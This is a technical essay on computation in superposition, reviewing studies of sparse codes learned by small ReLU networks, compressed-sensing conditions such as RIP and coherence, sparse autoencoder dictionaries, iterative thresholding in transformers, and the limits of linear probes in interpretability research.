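Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made this change in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained 50 neurons without biases on 100 features, with an average of two active at a time. Under squared error, the network still learned only half the functions. Under the fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was 28 times higher. The outputs had an average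 slope of 0.81, close to the 0.82 from the calculation. The measured advantage is smaller than 90, as expected when several features can be active and the interference is uneven.

The other exponents tested gave similar results to 4. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the standard deviation of the error across features was between 3 and 5 percent of the mean, compared with about 100 percent for squared error.

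### A sparse code with a linear readout

Each input feature connects to between five and seven neurons with large positive weights, averaging 0.34, and to the others with small negative weights, averaging −0.02. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the set of neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so the network spreads the features evenly over its neurons.

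One experiment tested whether the codewords identify the features by moving the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another feature's codeword of the same length. The largest output switched to the second feature in every case. Because the experiment changes the activations and observes the network's own output, it shows which readout the network uses as well as what its activations contain.

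The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. The cosine between the output weights and this pseudoinverse, with each matrix flattened into a vector, is 0.996. For an encoding A, the pseudoinverse is Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, the least-squares decoder introduced earlier. The table shows how the loss changes when simpler parts replace the learned ones. The three-number encoders use one weight for neurons inside a codeword and another for neurons outside it, and the third number scales the decoder.

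| Encoder | Decoder | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 1.00 |
| Trained | Pseudoinverse, substituted after training | 1.15 |
| Trained together with a pseudoinverse decoder | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Learned codewords, three numbers | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords with small overlaps, three numbers | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, three numbers | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
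| Naive solution | One neuron per learned feature | 28 |

Each designed codeword has five neurons, and each neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The designed codewords do as well as the learned ones under the same simplification, so the particular sets of neurons that training found matter little. Keeping the overlaps between codewords small matters more, since random codewords have a loss about 70 percent higher than the designed ones.

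The variation in weights within codewords is not fully explained, and forcing the weights to be equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67 percent of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a larger network, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its errors were again spread evenly over the features, but the researchers didn't check whether the network used the same code.

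They describe their network as an apparent example of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed for pairwise ANDs. But it computes ReLUs of continuous values rather than ANDs, and it has only one hidden layer, so it doesn't show whether training produces error correction.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, independently trained a one-layer ReLU network on a related task. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the network must output a fixed value for each active feature, regardless of the feature's strength. It also learned a binary code, with a decoder similar but not identical to a scaled pseudoinverse. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records each item by marking several positions in a shared array, much as these networks represent each feature on several shared neurons.

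*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) likewise explains several small trained networks through codes in which features share neurons, and reads these codes directly from the weight matrices. But training doesn't always produce sparse codes. *Compressed Computation*, which trained a layer on all pairwise ANDs, found dense circuits.

### Does the learned code meet the conditions?

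We can test the earlier conditions on the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim using its reported weights. Suppose all weights inside codewords are equal. Each neuron belongs to at least ten codewords, so we can pick four features that share a neuron. Even if their codewords have the maximum length of seven, any two of the feature directions have a cosine of at least 1/7. The inner-product matrix of the four directions then has an eigenvalue of at least 1 + 3/7, so δ_4 is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Candès's guarantee for two active features requires δ_4 below 0.414, so it doesn't cover the average number of features active in training.

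The coherence guarantee probably doesn't either. Fifty neurons can form 1,225 pairs, and the 100 codewords together contain about that many. Unless the codewords form a nearly perfect combinatorial design, at least two of them share a pair of neurons. Two codewords of average length that share two neurons have a cosine of about 0.36, and with μ = 0.36 the guarantee covers only one active feature.

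The row condition is easier to satisfy. For on/off features and average weights, two codewords that share two neurons interfere by about 0.33. If no two codewords share more than two neurons, a feature that is off reads at most about 0.65 when two others are on, while a feature that is on reads at least about 0.94. A threshold can therefore separate on features from off ones, even though neither certificate applies.

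These readings use the learned readout direction b_i, which is a little under ten degrees from the feature direction a_i. The difference comes from the feature's small negative input weights to neurons outside the codeword. When the feature is active, the ReLU sets those neurons to zero, so the negative weights don't appear in a_i. But the output weights resemble the input weights, so b_i has small negative entries for those neurons.

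The tilt helps because the feature directions have no negative entries, so all interference is positive with a tied readout, and the negative entries in b_i subtract part of it. If we treat every pair of codewords as sharing one neuron or none, the root-mean-square interference is 0.134 for a tied readout and 0.106 for the learned one. The rank inequality gives a lower bound of 0.1005 for any code of this size, so the untied readout removes most of the avoidable interference. The coherence of the encoding doesn't reflect this improvement because A stays the same.

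*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows why a pseudoinverse is a natural result of training. Suppose we want to read feature i with b_i·a_i = 1 and as little squared interference as possible. The squares of all the entries in row i of M add up to b_iᵀ(AAᵀ)b_i, and minimizing this sum gives

b_i = (AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i / h_i, where h_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i.

This is the pseudoinverse readout, rescaled so that each feature's readout is 1 when only that feature is on. The squared interference remaining in feature i's row sums to 1/h_i − 1, where h_i is the feature's leverage. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all m features add up to d. A feature with low leverage is hard to separate from the others.

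With this readout, the interference between features i and j is a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_j/h_i, so it depends on how much their directions overlap after we rescale the space so that all features together have the same total squared length in every direction. As in the earlier examples, features can stay readable even when their directions share a large component that raises the coherence of A. If a network's readout weights are known, it makes more sense to compute M and check its rows.

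### Interference in dictionaries from language models

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* uses the directions that sparse autoencoders learn from a model's activations. The study covers 24 sets of these directions, called dictionaries, and 16 weight matrices from the layers of another language model. It scales all directions to length 1 and finds the lowest mean squared interference any linear readout can achieve. It then divides this by the square of the Welch bound, which is the lowest value possible for the same m and d.

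Random directions come very close to this minimum, with ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 learned matrices were further from it, with ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018. A low ratio is therefore not evidence that training arranged the features well, since random directions have lower ratios.

The study also compares dictionaries trained on the language model SmolLM2-135M with dictionaries trained in the same way on a copy with random weights. Ratios for the random copy were between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and the trained model's ratio was higher in all ten layers, so fitting an autoencoder doesn't produce the extra interference by itself. The comparison uses only one pair of models.

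An average can hide features that no readout can separate. A dictionary made of several copies of one set of perpendicular directions has a ratio of exactly 1, but features that share a direction are indistinguishable. The study therefore also computes a number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to have no working one-step readout. The learned matrices reached this point at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than random directions with the same m and d. Like the row condition, this result concerns the worst combination of features, which may never occur in text.

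How well these results describe the language model's own features depends on the autoencoder. A dictionary can contain directions that are never active on real data but still change the leverage of the others. The measurements also show how well the best linear readout could perform with the dictionary, but the model's next layer may use a different readout.

The same study trained 400 small networks and again found a large difference between losses. Under squared error, the ratio was between 18.6 and 32.3, and at least one feature was unreadable even when active alone. Under the fourth-power loss, the ratio was 1.0002, and at a width of 400 neurons every feature tested was readable when at most 10 features were active in total. Before training the networks, the study predicted a limit of 10.79 for this width, and it then measured 10.51. It tested only some of the features at the larger widths,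 so the true limit may be lower. The advantage over random directions shrank from 42 to 18 percent as width increased.

### Do overlapping directions predict errors?

If interference causes a model's errors, the model should fail more often on combinations of concepts whose directions overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, test this without running the model on the combinations themselves. They take a set S of directions relevant to an input, add up each direction's absolute cosines with the others, and use the largest total:

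α(S) = max over i in S of Σ_{j∈S, j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|.

They call this local cumulative coherence. Unlike μ, it concerns only the features that matter for one kind of input.

The choice comes from the theory of nonlinear decoding. Lu and colleagues use a compressed-sensing theorem by Adcock, Boyer and Brugiapaglia to conclude that, if the decoder considers only features in S, on the order of α(S) log²(m/p) dimensions are enough for reliable recovery from noisy activations, with failure probability p.

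For linear decoding, they derive a different quantity. Suppose that some ideal readout has error at most ε, but the network's actual readout directions each differ from the ideal ones by a vector of length at most η. The change in any reading is then at most η times the length of h. If A_k contains the directions of the k active features, and ‖A_k‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, the total error is at most

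ε + ηk‖A_k‖.

The proof also works with √k in place of k, because k values between −1 and 1 form a vector of length at most √k. For unit-length directions, ‖A_k‖² corresponds to the upper limit 1 + δ in the RIP inequality. It is easy to compute because it involves one particular set of columns instead of all sets.

This bound gives only weak support for the idea that overlap causes many errors. With two active features, ‖A_k‖ is √(1 + |c|), where c is the cosine between their directions. It rises from 1 for perpendicular directions to 1.41 for identical ones, so the second term grows by at most 41 percent. Lu and colleagues can't compute ‖A_k‖ in their experiments, because the active features are unknown until the model processes the input. They use α(S), divided by the number of directions in S, as their measure throughout.

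The first set of experiments uses small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". The second uses questions that combine two facts, such as "When was the author of *1984* born?", and includes only those for which the model gives each fact correctly when asked for it separately. The third uses questions about facts in ten languages and compares the direction of a fact, taken from its English version, with directions common in each of the other languages.

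Lu and colleagues score the predictions by ranking the examples from highest to lowest overlap and computing the area under the precision–recall curve for finding failures. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the model's failure rate.

| Task and model | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Two facts, OLMo-7B | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Two facts, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.699 | 0.603 |
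| Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B (largest gain of ten languages) | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Korean, Llama-3.2-3B (smallest gain) | 0.769 | 0.710 |
| Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.226 | 0.237 |

On the language task with Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the measure beat the failure rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language, all except Chinese on Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may recall some facts directly in Chinese, since its training data contain a lot of Chinese text.

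The measure is useful for choosing what to test, but most of the variation in errors has other causes. On the two-fact questions, its correlation with a correct answer was −0.21 for Llama-3.2-3B, or about 4 percent of the variance. The sign of this correlation depends on a preprocessing step. Representations of similar prompts form clusters, and Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's mean before computing cosines. Without this subtraction, the correlation for Llama was +0.18. The raw overlaps thus mainly reflected the type of prompt, another case in which a shared component distorts coherence.

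The SCAN experiments allow tighter controls because the training data are known. The relationship mostly held among commands with the same number of concepts, and the measure correlated more strongly with errors than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings. Lu and colleagues also took 75 networks that differed only in their random seed and compared how well their rankings predicted each network's errors. If a network's own geometry added nothing to what the training data determine, its own ranking should on average have come 38th out of 75, counting from the worst predictor. It came 42nd, a statistically significant but small difference, so the overlaps mostly predict which commands are hard for all the networks.

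These correlations don't show that interference causes the errors, because concepts with similar directions may also be similar in meaning or hard to combine for other reasons. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing the overlap between two directions while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

### Output layers and activation plateaus

The output layer of a language model has one readout direction for each possible next token, and there are usually many more tokens than dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured the overlaps between these directions in several families of models. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, as it is for random directions.

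As with the dictionaries, agreement with random directions doesn't show that training found an efficient arrangement. The measurement also concerns the readout directions in B instead of the feature directions in A. Feature directions can be chosen so that overlapping readout directions respond to the right ones, just as a readout can separate overlapping feature directions. And a language model computes probabilities by comparing the output readings of all tokens, so a token's probability depends on more than its own reading.

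The plateaus that Hänni and colleagues cite are a different kind of evidence, because they concern how the rest of the network responds to an error. When researchers shift GPT-2's activations, its output barely changes until the shift reaches a certain size. The staircase function in the error-correction layer would have this effect, since it removes small errors and passes on large ones. But the output could also stay nearly constant because later layers respond weakly to most directions, or because the model already assigns a high probability to one next token. A more direct test would check whether an error in one feature's reading shrinks from layer to layer while a real change in that feature persists.

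### What a successful probe leaves open

Researchers often look for features in language models with linear probes, which are readout directions fitted to labelled examples. A successful probe shows that some b_i works on the tested inputs. Shi and colleagues place such results near the lower end of their scale of evidence, because the network may not use the information, or may read it along another direction. Showing that the network uses a feature requires an intervention, such as changing the feature's value and measuring the effect on behaviour.

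*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives an example in which fitted probes differ from the network's own readout. For the small networks trained with the fourth-power loss, the possible probes included the network's learned decoder, but above a certain width the fitting procedure always chose a probe that scored worse than this decoder on the procedure's own validation objective. A probe's direction and failure rate may therefore differ from those of the network's own readout.

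None of these studies reports a RIP constant for learned weights. They instead measure average interference, overlaps within small sets of concepts, and overlaps between output directions. RIP constants would be easy to compute for small networks. With 100 features there are about 3.9 million sets of four, and a computer can find the eigenvalues for all of them in minutes. For the dictionaries of language models, exact constants are infeasible to compute except for very small k, but coherence takes little compute.

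The more useful missing measurement is the interference matrix of a layer inside a language model. Computing it requires both the directions in which the model writes its features and the directions along which later neurons read them. Sparse autoencoders estimate the write directions. The next layer's weights contain the read directions, but a neuron's weights usually combine readings of several features. Researchers would have to separate these readings before applying the row condition to the readouts the model actually uses.

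## When do the compressed-sensing conditions matter after all?

The compressed-sensing conditions matter when something more powerful than a single layer reads the features, such as several layers in a row or a researcher using a computer. Every decoder also needs a weak form of the RIP, because no decoder can distinguish two inputs that produce the same activations.

### Limits on every decoder

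Suppose that features can take any real values. By the earlier spark argument, different k-sparse vectors always have different activations if and only if every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent.

The weakest form of the RIP of order 2k requires every set of 2k columns of A to be linearly independent. The inner-product matrix of each set then has only positive eigenvalues, and rescaling A puts all these eigenvalues between 1 − δ and 1 + δ for some δ below 1. Invertible linear maps of the activations preserve this independence but can change coherence.

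Independence alone doesn't require many dimensions. In 2k dimensions, any 2k randomly drawn directions are independent with probability 1, so 40 dimensions are enough for 20 active features, however many features there are in total. But this assumes the decoder receives the activations exactly.

A decoder that tolerates small errors needs more. Suppose that its error is never more than C times the length of the disturbance in the activations. Take any 2k-sparse vector w and write it as the difference of two k-sparse vectors z and z′. The point halfway between Az and Az′ is at a distance of ‖Aw‖/2 from each. The decoder returns a single answer for this point, and that answer must be within C‖Aw‖/2 of both z and z′. Hence

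‖w‖ ≤ C‖Aw‖ for every 2k-sparse w.

This is the lower half of the RIP inequality, with 1 − δ = 1/C². For real-valued features, every stable decoder needs it, including decoders far more powerful than ℓ1 minimization.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the RIP to estimate how many features can be active at once. For 4,096 dimensions and ten million features, the estimate is about 185, and the paper claims that no procedure can guarantee unique recovery beyond this number. This claim is too strong, because the formula describes when random matrices have the RIP, which is sufficient but not necessary for unique recovery. With exact activations and random directions, recovery is unique for up to 2,048 active features. The figure of 185 is more plausible as a rough limit for decoders that must tolerate noise.

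On/off features require much less than linear independence of their directions. Different sets of active features only have to produce different sums of directions, so A must not send any nonzero vector with entries −1, 0 and 1 to zero. (With at most k active features, only vectors with at most k entries of each sign matter.) In the example of five features in four dimensions, A sends only the multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1, −2) to zero, and no nonzero multiple has only −1, 0 and 1 as entries. All 32 combinations of on/off features therefore produce different activations, although real-valued features are only guaranteed to be recoverable when at most two are active.

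In the earlier one-dimensional example with directions 1, 2, 4 and so on, coherence is 1 and every pair of columns is linearly dependent, yet each combination of active features gives a different sum. So a violation of the RIP doesn't show that on/off features are unrecoverable.

Noise rules out such extreme packing here too. If inputs must remain distinguishable under every error of length up to ½, their activations must be at least 1 apart, so balls of radius ½ around them can't overlap. If no activation vector is longer than R, these balls all fit inside a ball of radius R + ½, and comparing volumes gives at most (1 + 2R)^d inputs. For 20 active features out of a million and R = √20, the length of a sum of 20 perpendicular unit vectors, d must be at least 102. A one-step readout that works on every such input needs at least 361 dimensions even without noise.

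These limits can show that a layer has lost information, for example if two features have the same direction, but not that the next layer can use the information that remains. The five-feature example passes the test for every combination, but no one-step readout works for feature 5 when two features can be active.

### Repeated thresholding approaches ℓ1 minimization

A network has many layers, so it could in principle decode its features gradually. The standard algorithm for this is iterative soft thresholding, or ISTA. It solves the lasso, which minimizes

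½‖h − Aẑ‖² + λ(|ẑ_1| + … + |ẑ_m|),

where λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Each step changes the estimate ẑ so that Aẑ fits the activations better, then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it would change sign. If features can't be negative, this last operation is ReLU(x − θ) with a constant θ, as Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, point out. One step of ISTA is then

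ẑ ← ReLU(ẑ + ηAᵀ(h − Aẑ) − ηλ),

with a step size η no larger than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. This is a linear map of ẑ and h, followed by a bias and a ReLU.

If the algorithm starts from ẑ = 0, its first step gives ReLU(ηAᵀh − ηλ), a tied one-step readout. From the second step on, the term −ηAᵀAẑ subtracts the interference predicted from the current estimates, which a one-step readout can't do. If feature 1 appears to be on, the algorithm lowers its estimate for every feature whose direction has a positive overlap with a_1.

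The table shows the estimate for feature 5 in the five-feature example, with η = ½ and λ = 0.1.

| Steps | Feature 5 on alone | Features 1 and 2 on instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

After one step the two inputs cannot be distinguished. With more steps, the estimates separate and approach 0.9 and 0. The first falls short of 1 because the penalty shrinks active values by λ. As λ goes to zero, the lasso solution approaches that of ℓ1 minimization, so the RIP guarantees describe what this procedure can recover if it runs for long enough.

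The number of steps is a practical problem. Barin Pacela and colleagues say that even FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, typically takes 100 to 300. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun introduced learned ISTA, or LISTA, which treats each step as a network layer and trains its matrices and thresholds. According to Barin Pacela and colleagues, LISTA reaches similar accuracy in 10 to 20 layers, which is within the depth of a language model.

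Width is a more serious obstacle, because the algorithm has to store all m entries of ẑ between steps, and they don't fit into d dimensions. The hidden layers inside a transformer's blocks are usually a few times wider than the activations they read, so they could hold some extra estimates, but not estimates for a hundred features per dimension. A network that decodes this way would need a more compact version of the algorithm.

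For on/off features, a network also has better options than a general-purpose algorithm. In the five-feature example, the first activation is h_1 = z_1 + z_5/2, which is 0, ½, 1 or 1½. The function

2·ReLU(h_1) − 4·ReLU(h_1 − ½) + 4·ReLU(h_1 − 1)

is 0, 1, 0 and 1 at these four values, so it equals z_5 for all 32 inputs. Three neurons and a second linear map are enough here, whereas ISTA takes many steps and fails if too many features are active. The RIP tells us when ℓ1 minimization works, which is sufficient for a deep decoder but not necessary.

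### Guarantees for layered thresholding

In Papyan and colleagues' account of depth, each layer decodes a new set of features instead of refining the previous layer's estimates. Their model assumes that the input is a sparse combination of the columns of one matrix, that the coefficients of this combination are themselves a sparse combination of the columns of a second matrix, and so on. Decoding by thresholding one level at a time then has the same form as the forward pass of a ReLU network, with one thresholding step per layer.

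Their guarantee relies on the coherence μ of each layer's matrix. Suppose that the active values in a layer lie between z_min and z_max in size, and that the layer's input has an error of length at most e. Thresholding identifies the correct features if

k < (1 + z_min/(μ z_max))/2 − e/(μ z_max),

and the error it passes on has length at most √k (e + (k − 1)μ z_max). For e = 0, this is the thresholding condition from earlier. In a convolutional network, k and the errors refer to small neighbourhoods of the input instead of the whole input, which makes the condition much easier to satisfy.

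These formulas are for a threshold that leaves large readings unchanged. A ReLU with a negative bias also lowers the readings of active features, which adds to the error.

The error bound grows quickly with depth. With μ = 0.01, five active features and all active values equal to 1, it is 0.09 after the first layer, 0.29 after the second and 0.74 after the third. The condition for the fourth layer fails, even though a single layer with the same coherence could handle 50 active features. Real errors may be much smaller, since the bound assumes that interference terms never cancel.

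*Towards an understanding of CNNs* (2018) describes these guarantees as uniform and heavily reliant on coherence. They therefore have the same √d limit as single-layer coherence guarantees, except that k counts active features locally. Papyan and colleagues also propose replacing each thresholding step with ℓ1 minimization, which has better guarantees. They connect this approach to recurrent networks, where a layer runs several times.

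### Can transformers do this, and do they?

*On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can implement a version of LISTA. The attention part of each block computes the linear update, and the ReLU layer after it applies the soft threshold. With suitable weights, the error in the recovered vector shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks. Vompa's argument about denser packing in language models relies on this result.

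In the theorem, the transformer receives the measurement matrix and the measurements as a series of input examples and has to infer the sparse vector that connects them. For m unknown entries, its activations have 2m + 2 dimensions, so each entry of the estimate has its own coordinate. Recovering a layer's own features from superposition is a different task, because the matrix would be fixed in the network's weights and there would be fewer dimensions than features.

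The theorem also requires many measurements. To prove fast convergence, Liu and colleagues need the learned update to have low coherence with the measurement matrix, which makes the required number of measurements proportional to k² log m. A one-step readout already achieves this scaling, so the theorem doesn't establish the near-linear growth in k that makes ℓ1 minimization attractive. For three active entries out of 20 and a failure probability of ten percent, the theorem requires about 5,100 measurements divided by an unspecified constant.

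The experiments go far beyond that, using only ten measurements for the same 20 unknowns. Liu and colleagues trained a small transformer with 12 blocks and a larger one based on GPT-2 to predict the next measurement. Both had a lower error than ISTA, FISTA and the LISTA-type algorithm from the theorem. When the nonzero entries were always among the first ten, both transformers improved further, as did a version of the LISTA-type algorithm that used this information.

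Trained transformers can solve sparse recovery problems well, but Liu and colleagues compared only prediction errors and didn't examine what happens inside the networks. The transformers did better than the algorithm from the theorem, so they may well use a different method.

Evidence about the features of language models is weaker still. Vompa writes that it is unknown how much these models use such decoding. Subtracting interference would leave a recognizable pattern in the weights, because the estimate for feature j would have to inhibit feature i in proportion to the overlap a_i·a_j. Researchers could look for this pattern first in a small network whose feature directions they know, then in a language model.

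### What an outside observer can recover

A researcher who records a network's activations can run any algorithm on them. If she also knows the feature directions, the RIP guarantees for ℓ1 minimization apply directly. Barin Pacela and colleagues test how much this helps when features occur in new combinations.

The paper's smallest example has three features in two dimensions. In the training data, feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. A probe for feature 1 can then succeed in training by relying partly on feature 2. This shortcut fails on the test data, where features 1 and 3 do occur together.

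The larger experiments use the same idea with 50 to 10,000 features and random directions. Active features take random values between 0 and 1, and the task is to decide whether feature 1 is above 0.5. The other active features come only from the first half of the list during training and only from the second half during testing. With k = 10 active features out of m, the number of dimensions is about 2k log(m/k), which is 47 for m = 100.

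Barin Pacela and colleagues compare FISTA, which solves the lasso separately for each input, with linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder. They run FISTA both with the true feature directions and with directions learned from the data. For each method, they match the recovered features to the true ones and average the correlations. They also train a simple classifier on the recovered features and measure its accuracy on the new combinations.

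With the true directions, FISTA was about 97 percent accurate on new combinations at every size. The correlation with the true features was also high, although the paper gives the minimum as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another. These results agree with the theory that the activations contain enough information and that new combinations make no difference to a decoder that solves each input from scratch.

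When the true directions were unknown, the results of dictionary learning depended on the number of features. This method alternates between estimating the features with FISTA and updating the directions. With 100 features and at least 1,000 training examples, it was 88 percent accurate on new combinations, compared with 68 percent for a linear probe. With 10,000 features, its correlation with the true features fell to about 0.3, and it was less accurate than the probe.

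Most sparse autoencoders did worse, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.5. To test whether their encoders, which are one-step readouts, were the cause, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept the directions that each autoencoder had learned and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation barely improved, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, while dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked. Tuning the sparsity penalty helped some autoencoders, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4 at 5,000 features, but the correlation remained far below what FISTA achieved with the true directions.

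The main problem was therefore the learned directions. At 5,000 features, both the autoencoders and dictionary learning found directions whose cosine with the true ones was only about 0.2 to 0.35. At 100 features, an autoencoder that keeps the k largest readings did better, with an average cosine of 0.93. Dictionary learning that started from this autoencoder's directions reached a correlation of 0.94 in five rounds, compared with about 50 rounds from random directions. But the advantage disappeared at 5,000 features.

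The RIP guarantees that an observer can recover the features if A contains the right directions, but it doesn't help her find those directions. A random matrix is useless as an estimate of a network's feature directions, yet it usually has excellent RIP constants and low coherence. Calculating these quantities for a learned dictionary therefore can't show that its directions are correct.

At 10,000 features, the linear probes' predictions had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true values, which Barin Pacela and colleagues take as evidence that the features aren't linearly accessible. But with about 139 dimensions, the d/m limit on explained variance already keeps the average correlation below about 0.12. The same probes still separated values of feature 1 above 0.5 from lower ones well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93 on new combinations, where 0.5 is chance and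 1 is perfect.

### An autoencoder that refines its estimates

Vompa tries to improve a sparse autoencoder's encoder by adding iterations. The method, IHT-SAE, starts with the usual one-step estimate and keeps the k largest values. It then computes the part of the activations that this estimate doesn't account for, projects it onto the autoencoder's feature directions, adds the result to the estimate and again keeps the k largest values. This is iterative hard thresholding, which sets small entries to zero without shrinking the rest. Training adjusts the size of each step.

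Vompa compared it with a standard autoencoder and with one based on matching pursuit, a simpler version of the orthogonal matching pursuit described earlier. The test used activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active features and four times as many features as dimensions. The added loss in the table is the increase in the original model's error when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations, averaged over three training runs.

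| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| 4 refinements | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| 8 refinements | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| 16 refinements | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Refinement clearly helped on CLIP. On Qwen it changed almost nothing after four steps and made results worse after eight, while matching pursuit more than halved the added loss. Vompa attributes this to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract before it estimates the smaller ones. The differences in feature strength that make one-step thresholding difficult thus also affect which iterative method works best.

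Better reconstruction is only indirect evidence of better features, since experiments by Barin Pacela and colleagues show that an autoencoder's directions can be mostly wrong. Vompa also tested the method on synthetic data with known features, where the refinements made it better at identifying the active ones.

### Why the observer and the network can disagree

An observer's success in recovering a feature doesn't show that the network can use it. In our example, where a layer stores five features in four dimensions, ℓ1 minimization would recover feature 5 whenever at most two features were active. A researcher might then draw a diagram in which a neuron in the next layer responds to feature 5, but as shown earlier, no neuron there can do this reliably. The network could still use feature 5 one layer later, after three neurons like the ones above have separated it from the other features.

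The reverse mistake is to conclude from a failed linear probe that a feature is absent. In the same example, a linear probe for feature 5 would fail even though the activations determine the feature's value exactly. For this reason, Shi and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of superposition. Whether a feature is recoverable from a layer depends on which decoders we allow, and an observer can use many more decoders than the next layer can.

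A linear probe with a threshold is better suited to testing what the next layer can read, because it has the same form as a neuron. But such a probe may fail only because the fitting procedure chose a poor direction. In the experiments with new combinations, for example, the training data favored probes that relied on accompanying features. If we know the feature directions, the linear program from earlier can determine whether any direction works for all allowed inputs. We don't know them for a language model, so we can't tell from a failed probe whether the feature is missing, the feature takes more than one step to read, or the probe's training data were too narrow.
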